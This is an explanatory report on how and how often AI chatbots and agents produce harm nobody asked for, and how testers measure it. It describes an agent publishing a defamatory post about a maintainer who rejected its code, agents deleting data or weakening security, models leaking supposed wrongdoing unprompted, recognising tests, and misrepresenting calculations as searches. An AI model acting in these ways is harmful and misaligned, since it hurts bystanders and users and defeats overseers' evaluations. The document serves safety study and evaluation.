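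The numerator compares the conversation with the good and bad answers. If the conversation is closer to the bad ones, the output turns bad at once. The denominator is positive when good answers overlap more with bad answers than with one another, so that every good statement pulls the model towards a bad one. If the denominator is negative, the output can stay good indefinitely.

The paper illustrates this with lists of only two numbers: (0.4, −0.3) for a neutral question, (0.8, 0) for B and (0.9, 0.5) for D. The table shows the formula's results for these values, with T = 1.

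| Conversation so far | N before rounding | Good statements before the first bad one |
|---|---|---|
| The question, twice | 2.0 | 2 |
| The same, plus two remarks that lean towards D (0.2, 0.2) | 0.1 | 1 |
| The same, plus two remarks that lean away from D (−0.2, −0.2) | 3.3 | 4 |

Earlier remarks can therefore bring the tipping point closer or delay it, even if the question stays the same.

To test the formula, Johnson and Huo asked six small models whether the Earth is flat, whether vaccines are dangerous and whether it is fun to hurt people. In 16 of the 18 cases, the formula correctly predicted whether bad content would come at once or later. Always guessing "at once" would have been right in 13 cases, and with so few cases, a difference of three could easily be due to chance. A seventh, larger model brought the result to 19 out of 21, or 18 out of 19 without two borderline cases. Homeland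 Security Newswire's *Simple Math Formula Predicts When AI Chatbots Will Go Rogue* gives only the 18 out of 19. All 21 cases come from the same three questions, so they are weaker evidence than 21 unrelated cases would be.

The formula handles negation poorly, because "The Earth is not flat" shares most of its words with the bad answer. The models were versions of GPT-2, Pythia and OPT, the largest with 12 billion weights. Wei Xing, an AI lecturer at the University of Sheffield, told Live Science that the models are old and basic, the formula cannot represent safety training, and the results do not provide significant evidence for the conclusions. Johnson replied that current systems have the same mechanical blueprint. They share the same basic design, but fine-tuning could change where good and bad answers lie, and the two physicists acknowledge that it might prevent tipping for some prompts.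 Nautilus' *A Recipe for Stopping AI from Going Rogue* reports that they could not test ChatGPT or Claude because outsiders cannot see inside those models.

The closest evidence on commercial chatbots comes from a related paper, *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2026). Johnson and Huo analysed 207,443 chatbot replies from a Stanford collection of chat logs from 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The table gives odds ratios for a bad reply, where 1 means no relationship.

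| Predictor | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Share of earlier content that was bad | 4.7 | 3.5 to 6.4 |
| The user's latest message was bad | 2.7 | 1.7 to 4.2 |
| Length of the conversation so far | 1.04 | 0.92 to 1.17 |

As in the invented physics example, length made little difference once the analysis accounted for the earlier content. The researchers argue that only their theory predicts this order. But the first two ratios are hard to compare, because a share is a matter of degree while a message is either bad or not. Any process in which bad replies lead to more bad replies would produce a similar pattern. The analysis used labels for the messages, not the models' internal numbers, so it did not test the formula itself.

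### How much the user contributes

A distressed user looking for sympathy can steer a conversation towards harm without wanting harm. Lu and colleagues found that emotional disclosures, such as an account of hands shaking in a pottery class, were among the messages that moved models away from the assistant character. Conversations can also turn harmful quickly. Straight Arrow's *Why some chatbots keep talking when they’ve stopped making sense* describes research in which language models failed 88% of the time, by the researchers' definition, with users who showed symptoms consistent with mental illness. The failures took an average of 9.21 turns.

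Some users also give a chatbot more influence than it should have. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations, found people treating an AI assistant as an authority. The assistant wrote complete scripts for personal decisions, and users appeared to follow them word for word. In some conversations of 50 to 100 exchanges or more, it wrote romantic messages, including the emojis, and specified how long to wait before sending them. A user who relies on a chatbot this much has fewer chances to notice a bad reply.

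It is still unclear whether chatbots cause delusions, make them worse or only reflect them. Brooks's case favours the first view, because he had no history of mental illness, though some people have a first episode without any chatbot. Lines's case fits the second better, because he had a diagnosis and a manic episode before the worst exchanges. The third view is that someone who is becoming ill writes increasingly strange messages, and the chatbot follows. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, the latest message influenced the chatbot's reply, which is compatible with this view. But their simulated users could not become ill, so the experiments cannot measure how the replies affect a person.

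Nolan cites an estimate of at least 17 reported cases of delusional spirals after long conversations with chatbots. These cases and the Stanford logs include only people who came to harm, so they cannot settle the question. Researchers would need to compare heavy chatbot users with similar people who are not heavy users, recording both groups' symptoms from the start. Adler thinks product design, the model's tendencies, the way some people use chatbots and the support companies provide all contribute.

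It is easier to judge the chatbot's output than to explain Lines's illness. In the replayed conversations, the same user messages led to a harmful reply in one version and a careful one in the other, so the user's words did not make a harmful reply inevitable. When Lines expressed fear that he was deluded, the chatbot could have suggested medical help. If the complaint is accurate, the chatbot instead told him that he might have a divine calling. That reply was unsolicited harmful output, whether or not it made his illness worse.

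## What happens when the system acts as an agent?

A chatbot's reply can frighten or mislead the person who reads it, but somebody has to act on the reply before it affects anything else. An agent can use software tools to publish a post, send an email or delete a file before anyone has read its output.

When a model acts as an agent, software gives it a goal and a list of tools. The model writes a command, the software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model uses all the text so far to write its next command. As in a long chat, each step builds on earlier ones, but some of an agent's steps also change things outside the conversation. An agent that misidentifies a folder's contents as temporary files may delete the folder, whereas a user who gets the same wrong answer from a chatbot may look inside first.

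The user of an agent also tends to state a goal and leave the steps to the software. "Make some room on my laptop" is a harmless request, but deleting ten years of family photographs is one way to fulfil it. The user asked only for space, so the deletion is unsolicited. Longer tasks create more opportunities for such a step. If each step has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful, a 200-step task has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰) of including at least one harmful step.

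### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on a volunteer programmer who had declined its code. The programmer, Scott Shambaugh, helps maintain matplotlib, a free Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers.

The agent proposed a faster way to combine columns of numbers and reported that it cut the running time by 36%. According to Willison (2026), it was responding to a task labelled "Good first issue". Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he had prepared the task for beginners, and that writing it up took him longer than making the change would have. The project also requires each contribution to involve a person who understands the code. He closed the agent's request, commenting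 that the task was "intended for human contributors".

About 30 minutes later, according to the blogger DeepakNess, the agent commented on the closed request with a link to a blog post about Shambaugh. In the post, which was about 1,100 words long, the agent claimed that he had felt threatened by an AI that could do his work and called this "insecurity, plain and simple". It had also searched his past contributions, and it accused him of hypocrisy because the project had accepted a 25% speed-up from him.

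In a second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), the agent says it researched Shambaugh, wrote a "scathing" post, published it and linked to it on the closed request. One of the lessons it drew was "Research is weaponizable". The agent's goal of getting a useful change accepted was harmless, but one of its steps towards that goal was to attack a named person.

In his first account, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Report 6870* (2026), Shambaugh says the agent presented hallucinated details as fact and used personal information it had found online. He thought that people who found the post might ask him about it, but that a chatbot screening job applications might just repeat it. About a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to the agent's blog. Ars Technica then ran an article about the case with quotations he had never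 written, and later admitted that AI had generated them.

The agent apologised but kept submitting code to other projects. The maintainers eventually decided the speed-up was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worth including.

### The operator's instructions

Six days after the attack, the person who was both the agent's operator and its user came forward anonymously and described a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent's job was to find bugs, fix them, submit the fixes and blog about the work. The operator claims to have sent it little more than replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack drew criticism, the operator told it only to "act more professional".

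The Decoder reports that the operator denies commissioning the post or reading it before publication. But the operator's statement, as Shambaugh reproduces it, includes the words "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". This clause comes between two denials, so the operator probably left out a "not".

The operator also released SOUL.md, the file that defines an OpenClaw agent's personality. It describes the agent as a "scientific programming God", and its instructions are to have strong opinions, support free speech and not "stand down" when right. It also includes the line "Don't be an asshole". The file contains no instruction to attack anyone and none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. The instructions to be outspoken resemble xAI's instruction that Grok should not be afraid to offend, which also described how to behave without naming a target.

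It is not clear who wrote the lines about standing down and free speech. The default version of the file includes an invitation for the agent to edit it, and the operator does not know when those lines appeared or changed. Spelling mistakes such as "Your a" suggest that a person wrote some of the file, while other parts read like AI text.

### Who ordered the attack?

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it or prompted it by hand in an ordinary chat.

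The agent's public activity supports the first explanation. Shambaugh found that it had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and had published the attack eight hours in. The research and the long posts also came too quickly for a person to have produced them by hand. But the operator is anonymous, could have messaged the agent at any time during those 59 hours, and may have invented the SOUL.md file. Somebody also created a cryptocurrency named after the agent soon after the story spread. That would give a hoaxer a motive, though Shambaugh suspects that unrelated opportunists created it.

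The activity record is good evidence that software wrote and published the post, but much weaker evidence that nobody ordered the attack, because one short message ordering it would not have appeared in the record. The attack was misuse if the operator ordered it, and unsolicited harmful output if the operator's account is true. The victim had never used the system.

The counterfactual test could show whether the lines in SOUL.md mattered, but only if it used the model that wrote the post. The operator switched between models from several companies, and according to the AI Incident Database's *mj rathbun* page, nobody has identified that model or the operator.

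In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an agent it was testing had used false identities to pressure a real maintainer, so the evidence that agents can behave this way no longer depends on one anonymous operator's account.

### Harmful actions from harmless instructions

In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched systematically for cases where ordinary instructions lead to damage. They studied agents that operate a computer much as a person does, by clicking and typing.

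They call an agent's behaviour "unintended" if it meets four conditions:

- It departs from what the user wanted.
- The instruction and everything the agent encounters on the computer are harmless.
- The action is unsafe.
- The agent works towards the harmful result and does not just slip.

In the main example, a user asks an agent to set up an account with limited access for remote logins. The agent turns on password logins for the whole system, which makes every account easier to attack. This counts because the agent misread the request and made the change deliberately. If the agent had clicked "Delete" instead of "Save" by accident, that would not count, even though the user would lose the file.

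To tell the two apart, the researchers read the reasoning that an agent writes as it works. They acknowledge that this reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its decision. OpenAI's Operator does not show its reasoning, so they could judge it only by its actions.

The researchers started from harmless tasks in OSWorld, a collection of everyday computer tasks for testing agents. For each task, a language model suggested a plausible harm and a slight rewording that made that harm more likely. In an invented example, "delete last month's log files" might become "clear out the old files we no longer need". Three models then scored the suggestions, and the researchers dropped any that were unrealistic, had no safe interpretation or told the agent to cause the harm. This left 361 pairs of a harm and a rewording, which they call seeds, from 66 tasks.

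An agent then carried out each reworded instruction, and another model judged whether the agent had done any harm. If it had not, GPT-5 analyzed the attempt and reworded the instruction again, for up to ten rounds per seed. The table shows how many seeds eventually led to harm.

| Agent | Operating-system tasks | Tasks using several programs | Harm rated high or critical (the two kinds of task) |
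|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 72.5% | 60.8% | 10.1% and 9.3% |
| Operator | 81.6% | 67.8% | 13.2% and 8.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 85.0% | 86.7% | 15.0% and 15.3% |

For Haiku and Operator, the researchers left out every task that had caused harm in any of five runs with its original wording. Opus costs more to run, so they used a random sample of 120 seeds without this check. The higher figures for Opus therefore do not mean that it is the most dangerous of the three.

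The automatic judge also overstated the harm. Three of the researchers reviewed a selection of the cases it had flagged as harmful and confirmed 79.5% of them. The gap was wider when Opus attempted operating-system tasks with the seeds that had caused the most severe harm with Haiku. The judge flagged harm for 93.3% of those seeds, while the human reviewers found it for 56.7%. The newer Claude 4.6 Opus still had a harm rate of 80% on such tasks, but that figure has had only a preliminary human check.

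In another experiment, researchers took 117 rewordings that people had confirmed to cause harm with Haiku or Opus and gave each one three times to seven other agents, without adapting the wording. Between 35% and 54% of the rewordings caused harm at least once, depending on the agent, so the weakness is not limited to one company's model.

Jones and colleagues used software to group 524 successful rewordings by shared features. Many omitted a limit that a person would take for granted. For example, vague requests to clean up led agents to delete too much. When instructions omitted such limits, the agents did not reliably preserve data, keep changes as small as the task allowed, or use only the access they needed.

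These percentages don't measure how often agents do harm in ordinary use. A search that finds a wording that makes an agent delete the wrong files counts as a success, whether one wording in 10,000 has that effect or half of them do. Repeated attempts also raise the figures. A task with a 10% risk of harm on each run, however the user words it, has a 59% chance of getting through five runs without harm, and then a 65% chance of causing harm at least once in ten more. Measuring the everyday rate requires monitoring agents in real use. The experiments also covered only harm to data and computer security, so they don't show how readily an agent would attack a person.

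### Authorship on Moltbook

According to the operator, MJ Rathbun had spent some time on Moltbook, a forum for agents that opened in late January 2026. Agents there seemed to claim consciousness, found a religion and publish manifestos declaring humanity obsolete. If nobody had requested the manifestos, they would be hostile, unsolicited public output. By 29 March, the site reported about 2.4 million posts and 14.3 million comments. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) collected them but could not determine which accounts were autonomous and which were directed or operated by people.

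People can influence what agents post on Moltbook in several ways. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how they write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. Some also got past the site's checks on agents to run spam campaigns. Researchers at the security company Wiz found that Moltbook had left its database open, exposing 1.5 million access tokens, according to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*. A token works like a password, so anyone who had one could post as the agent it belonged to.

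Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate the two kinds of post by their timing. OpenClaw wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, while a person may prompt it at any moment. Li measured the regularity of each account's posts with the coefficient of variation:

CoV = standard deviation of the intervals between posts / average interval.

Gaps of 3.8, 4, 4.2 and 4 hours give a CoV of about 0.04. Gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours have the same average but a CoV of about 1.4. The table shows the results for the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, out of almost 56,000 in the data.

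| CoV | Ning Li's interpretation | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1 | Unclear | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| Above 1 | Human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% |

Li also traced six phenomena that spread widely, and none started with a clearly autonomous account. Among accounts that posted often enough to classify, about 54% were "human-influenced", a category that includes agents that wrote their own posts after a person prompted them. Shambaugh incorrectly cites this figure as the share of Moltbook's activity produced by people pretending to be bots.

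*Autoreflection* (2026) accepts that very regular posting indicates automation but disputes that irregular posting indicates human direction. An agent may post irregularly because someone mentioned it, because its owner's laptop shut down, or because it checked the site and posted nothing. The 54.8% could therefore include many agents that nobody was directing. The 15.3% is uncertain too, because an operator can tell an agent what to write and let it post on schedule. For the same reason, MJ Rathbun's 59 hours of regular activity don't rule out an operator telling it what to write.

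Li's main check on the method used a 44-hour shutdown, after which people had to log their agents back in. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, a much larger share than usual. This shows that those accounts had attentive operators, but not that the operators wrote the posts. The shutdown could also distort the measure. An agent with nine gaps of four hours and one of 44 would have a CoV of about 1.5 if the long gap counted, and would look human-influenced. Two other possible signs of human involvement, promotional or task-related wording and the characteristics of the owner's account, showed no relationship with timing. Li concludes that they capture different aspects of human influence, but the result also means that they do not independently support the classification.

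*Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) reports interviews with the operators, who were asked how each agent's last few posts had come about and whether they had changed its instructions over time. The operators also passed on the interviewers' questions to the agents, including one about what the agent decided for itself. An operator may remember writing an instruction, but an agent that starts each session by reading its files may have no record of who wrote them. In a post about its own SOUL.md, MJ Rathbun wrote, "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me."

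## How is it detected, and how often does it occur?

In many safety tests, testers ask a model for something harmful, such as instructions for making a weapon, and count how often it refuses. A model can do well on such a test and still produce abuse that no one asked for, as the models trained on insecure code did. Testers have to look for unsolicited harmful output by sending prompts that do not request it. Nearly all the replies will be harmless, so testers need very many replies and a reliable way to identify the few harmful ones.

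### How well difficult prompts predict real use

OpenAI publishes safety reports, called system cards, with its models. They include results for "Challenging Prompts", which are real user messages that led an earlier model to misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared these results with the behaviour of four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, in real ChatGPT conversations. On the challenging prompts, all four had a failure rate of 0.0% for extremist content. In real use, the rate rose from 0.1 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5 to 4.6 for GPT-5.4.

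The challenging prompts also predicted change poorly. In 13 cases, the real rate of one kind of harmful content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The challenging prompts predicted the right direction in seven of them, about as often as chance would. One likely reason is that they test known weaknesses, which the developer has had time to correct, whereas a new model may fail on prompts the old one handled well.

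Models can also recognise many tests. When asked to sort transcripts into tests and real conversations, GPT-5.2 correctly labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from standard tests and mislabelled only 5.4% of the real conversations. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will get a misleadingly good score.

### Testing with neutral prompts

Real conversations are the best source of neutral prompts because they include inputs few testers would think to write, such as two badly copied quiz questions about grandparents. Developers can use their own logs, and outsiders can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to the release. Many researchers still use the unfinished sentences in RealToxicityPrompts, although some of them lead naturally to an insult.

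Testers have to remove prompts that request or hint at harm, wherever the prompts come from. They should keep prompts on dark subjects as a separate group, because a test that includes only recipes and holiday plans would miss the conversations about illness, grief and old age, where a cruel reply does the most damage.

Researchers then collect replies, usually several per prompt, and score them. A classifier is cheap enough to score millions. A language model with written instructions costs more but can take the prompt into account, for example by recognising that a threat is part of a story the user requested. People are slower, but they are needed to check the automatic scores, which overstated the harm in the study of computer-using agents. They should also review some replies that the software scored as harmless, to find out what it misses.

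### Finding the words responsible

In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) automate the counterfactual test. Their software replaces one word of a prompt with underscores, runs the new version many times, and checks whether the share of bad replies drops below a chosen threshold. It does this for every word and then tries combinations. They call a set of words an "explanation" if removing the whole set brings the share below the threshold but removing only part of it does not.

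The researchers drew 10 replies per prompt in most of their experiments, but 100 for toxicity because toxic replies were so rare. They ran the first 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts through two small models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B. Only 0.6% of OLMo's replies were toxic, and most prompts never led to a toxic reply. The worst prompt for LLaMA, a fragment about a "band of merry Trump-", led to a toxic reply in 27 of 100 runs, compared with 3 of 100 for OLMo. The study links to what appear to be the pretrained versions of both models, so its rates are weak evidence of how often chatbots produce toxic replies.

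Even 100 replies per version leave a lot to chance. OLMo gave 6 toxic replies in 100 to one prompt, about the website Breitbart and the Confederate flag, and the threshold was 5. If the true rate is 6% and hiding a word changes nothing, the count will still fall below 5 about 28% of the time. Hiding the word "Confederate" brought OLMo's count down to 0, which is much harder to attribute to chance. But hiding "Under" also brought LLaMA's count for this prompt from 9 to 0, and it is hard to see why that word should matter. The researchers also chose prompts because of their high counts, and some of those counts were probably high by chance. Running the original and altered prompts again with fresh samples would show which explanations hold up.

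The choice of score also matters, because an average can hide the risk that remains with a neutral prompt. Removing "horrible" from the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" made GPT-2's average story positive, but the model still wrote a good number of very negative stories.

### What a clean test shows

If every reply has the same independent probability p of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in N is

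1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

The table applies this formula to three failure rates.

| Failure rate | Chance of a failure in 1,000 test replies | In 10,000 | In 1 million | Expected failures in 100 million replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 10% | Over 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01% | 0.1% | 10% | 10 |

A test of 10,000 replies will usually miss a fault that would produce 1,000 harmful replies in 100 million. If the test finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p for which (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05. This is about 3 in 10,000, or roughly 3/N for a test of N replies. At 95% confidence, a test with no failures is therefore compatible with anything from zero to about 30,000 failures in 100 million similar replies.

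The bound requires independent trials, and repeated replies to the same prompt are not independent evidence about other prompts. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 leads to a harmful reply half the time and the other prompts never do. A tester who sends 10,000 different prompts once each has a 99% chance of seeing at least one failure. A tester who sends 100 prompts 100 times each also collects 10,000 replies, but has a 90% chance of picking no risky prompt. Sending many different prompts is therefore better for finding risky ones, though repetition is useful for measuring the risk of a particular prompt.

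When a failure is rare even for a given prompt, testers can use importance sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a version in which the researchers create an unsafe copy of the model by altering its internal activity. They draw replies from the copy and give each harmful reply the weight

weight = probability under the real model / probability under the unsafe copy.

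Importance sampling estimates how often a model would produce harm by sampling replies from an unsafe copy of it. The method weights each harmful reply by how likely it is under the real model relative to the copy, counts harmless replies as zero, and takes the average. Suppose 10 of 1,000 replies from the copy are harmful, and each is 10,000 times less likely under the real model. The estimate is 10 × 0.0001 / 1,000, or one in a million. Sampling the real model directly would take about three million replies for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. The estimate will be too low if the real model has a kind of failure that the unsafe copy seldom produces.

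Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, exaggerates the effect of fine-tuning instead. Its method compares the score of each possible next token before and after fine-tuning and enlarges the difference, so that a side effect too rare to notice becomes common. Goodfire cites Gemini's death message as an example of the behaviour it hopes to catch. The method can reveal a fault, but it doesn't measure how often the fault occurs in the model without the exaggeration.

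### False alarms

Large samples create another problem, because nobody can read ten million replies. Suppose that one reply in 100,000 is harmful, and that a classifier catches 90% of harmful replies but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In ten million replies, it would catch 90 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 100,000 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
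| Harmful replies | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless replies | 99,999 | 9,899,901 | 9,999,900 |

Only 90 of the 100,089 alarms are correct, or about 1 in 1,100. Counting every alarm as a harmful reply would give a rate of 1%, a thousand times too high. Subtracting the expected false alarms does not help much, because if the false-positive rate were 1.01% instead of 1%, there would be 1,000 more false alarms, ten times the number of harmful replies.

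A second check helps a great deal. If a language model reviews the alarms with the same accuracy, 81 harmful replies and about 1,000 harmless ones remain, few enough for people to read. That calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but both may wrongly flag a villain's speech in a children's story. The ten missed replies are even harder to deal with, since a reviewer would have to read about a million unflagged replies to find one. Testers therefore usually need a separate collection of known harmful examples to estimate how many harmful replies a classifier misses.

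### Forecasting from small samples

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict failures that have not yet happened in a test. Their method relies on the fact that a prompt with a harmless reply may still have a small chance of producing a harmful one. They call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability, p, and estimate it from many replies or from the model's own token probabilities. They then convert it into a score,

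ψ = −ln(−ln p).

The riskiest of n prompts is likely to score near the cut-off for the top 1/n of all prompts. Extreme value theory suggests that, for large n, this cut-off rises roughly linearly with ln n. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest test scores and extend it to the number of prompts expected in real use. The table illustrates this with invented figures and a line drawn from only two points.

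| Riskiest share of prompts | Elicitation probability at the cut-off | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 12.9% | Forecast |

Most of the experiments used requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, so they concern misuse. When the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all sample sizes. Some forecasts missed by much more, and the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look ready for release when it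 is not.

Another experiment is closer to unsolicited harm. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants with various personalities in fields such as sales and medicine. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet two-choice questions in which one answer was, for example, to avoid being switched off. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points, versus 12 for the simpler method. When no system prompt in the small sample had pushed that probability above 50%, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the forecasts were off by 14 points, versus 18 for the simpler method.

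Picking an answer from two options is very different from writing a threat, as the researchers acknowledge in more general terms. They also extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000 and assumed that future prompts would resemble those in the test. A popular chatbot would require extrapolating further, and its users' habits change.

### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues test a new model before its release using real conversations instead of invented prompts. They pick a random user message from a recent ChatGPT conversation and have the new model write the next reply, given the conversation up to that point. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, labels the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, it labels real replies in the same way, so the researchers can check how well the earlier results predicted the new model's behaviour.

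OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the real rate were 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7. In the largest error for GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted that the model would pass off calculations as web searches 1.7 times in 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. The researchers think most of the large errors came from correctable differences between their test software and the real product.

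OpenAI emphasises the 11 categories in which the real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The simulation beat a forecast of no change in 8 of them. This comparison favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change is wrong by at least that factor in every one of these categories. Across all 20 categories, the simulation did better in 11, and its average score was no better than the forecast's. The simulation is more useful for showing that something is about to get worse, which a forecast of no change can never do.

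OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, so it would probably have missed a reply as rare as the Gemini message may have been. The method replaces only one reply at a time, so it cannot follow a conversation that deteriorates over weeks. Early experiments with several replies, however, did not improve the estimates.

Outsiders can try a similar method with WildChat. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations, their estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. For a given kind of misbehaviour, the estimates based on WildChat were right about which of two models was better 64% of the time, which beats guessing but isn't reliable enough to settle a close comparison.

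### Automated audits

An automated audit uses one model to test another. In Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), a person writes a short description of a situation, and an "auditor" model plays the user, invents documents and tools, and talks to the model under test over many turns. The auditor can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach. A "judge" model then scores the transcript on 36 scales, such as deception and encouragement of delusions.

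Anthropic tested 14 models in 111 situations. Five models from three companies each served as auditor in every situation, producing 555 transcripts per tested model, and the same five judged every transcript. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had the best results overall, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored worst for deceiving users unprompted. Anthropic makes Claude, so including judges from other companies was a sensible precaution, and Anthropic found slight evidence that some judges gave better scores to models from their own family.

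Some of the situations test for behaviour nobody requested. In one, the user believes that a doctor is poisoning them, and the auditor checks whether the model encourages this belief. In another set, models working as agents found signs of wrongdoing in files while doing ordinary tasks, such as summarising documents. Some tried to report the organisation to outsiders even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. These agents had powerful tools and were explicitly told to act on their own, but nobody told them to leak anything.

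An auditor can easily spoil a test for unrequested harm by asking for the harm. Early versions of Petri asked leading questions or pressed the model until it misbehaved, and Anthropic rewrote the instructions to reduce this. In other test situations, the auditor openly requests harm, including one where it seeks a murder plan under the pretense of writing fiction. The scores average over all these situations, so Anthropic advises using them to compare models and not as rates. For example, a deception score of 0.1 would not mean that a model deceives one user in ten.

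Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) adds 70 situations and measures to make tests harder for models to recognise. A related tool, Bloom, generates many scenarios for a single behaviour, such as going along with a user's delusions. Anthropic reports Bloom's results as an "elicitation rate", the share of test conversations in which the behaviour scores at least 7 out of 10. Because these conversations are designed to bring the behaviour out, this rate too can be far higher than the rate in ordinary use.

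The non-profit Transluce trained models to write realistic, ordinary-looking prompts that bring out a chosen behaviour, using an estimate of the behaviour's minimum strength to guide the search. The prompts led some open-weight models, which anyone can download, to encourage self-harm. Transluce's *WeirdChat* (2026) lists more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in such models, from making up a user's name to encouraging self-harm. This is strong evidence that neutral-looking prompts can produce dangerous replies, but it cannot show how often users encounter them, because the search was designed to find failures.

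### Rates in real use

Monitoring real conversations comes closest to measuring how often such output occurs. The table gives the rates per 100,000 replies that Williams and colleagues measured in ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026.

| Content that broke OpenAI's rules | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
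| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Graphic violence | 7.7 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2.4 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 12.3 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

For GPT-5.4, harassment appeared in about one reply in 1,600, and unsafe help with self-harm in about one in 27,000. At the self-harm rate, 100 million similar replies would include about 3,700 with unsafe help. Most of the rates were higher for GPT-5.4 than for GPT-5, which is evidence against these problems fading as models improve. But the rate for a typical category varied more from week to week within one model than from one model to the next, and users may also have changed what they asked for.

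The measurements cover only Thinking models, the versions that reason before they answer, and only users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. They exclude business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and products that other companies build on the models. The smallest rates also depend heavily on the grader's accuracy. If GPT-5 Thinking wrongly flagged just 2 harmless replies in 100,000 for self-harm, false alarms would account for more than half of the measured rate of 3.7 per 100,000.

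These figures also mix requested and unrequested content. Users probably asked for much of the sexual content. Three other categories are closer to unsolicited harm, because few people want such replies. GPT-5.4 encouraged an unhealthy dependence on the chatbot in 32.1 replies per 100,000, and reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs in 5.2. It presented something as true although its own written reasoning indicated otherwise in 322.3 replies per 100,000, or about one in 310. Some of those statements would hurt no one, and this category excludes hallucinations that the model gave no sign of recognising.

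Other published rates use different denominators, and they cannot be ranked or averaged.

| What was counted | Rate | Out of | Were the prompts neutral? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment by GPT-5.4 | 0.06% | Replies in the ChatGPT sample | Mixed |
| Signs of political bias in ChatGPT | Under 0.01% | All replies, by OpenAI's estimate | Mixed |
| Toxic text from OLMo 2 1B | 0.6% | 100,000 continuations of 1,000 sentence openings | Not all |
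| Unsupported claims in Google's AI Overviews | About 11% | Factual claims in the overviews analysed | Mostly |
| Policy violations in AI Overviews | Under 1 in 7 million | Unique queries that produced an overview | Mixed |

The figure for political bias is from OpenAI, as Goethals and colleagues quote it. Those for AI Overviews are from the 2026 analysis and Google's 2024 statement described earlier. The last two rows concern the same product but differ by a factor of more than 700,000, mainly because the criterion for an unsupported claim is much easier to meet than the one for a policy violation.

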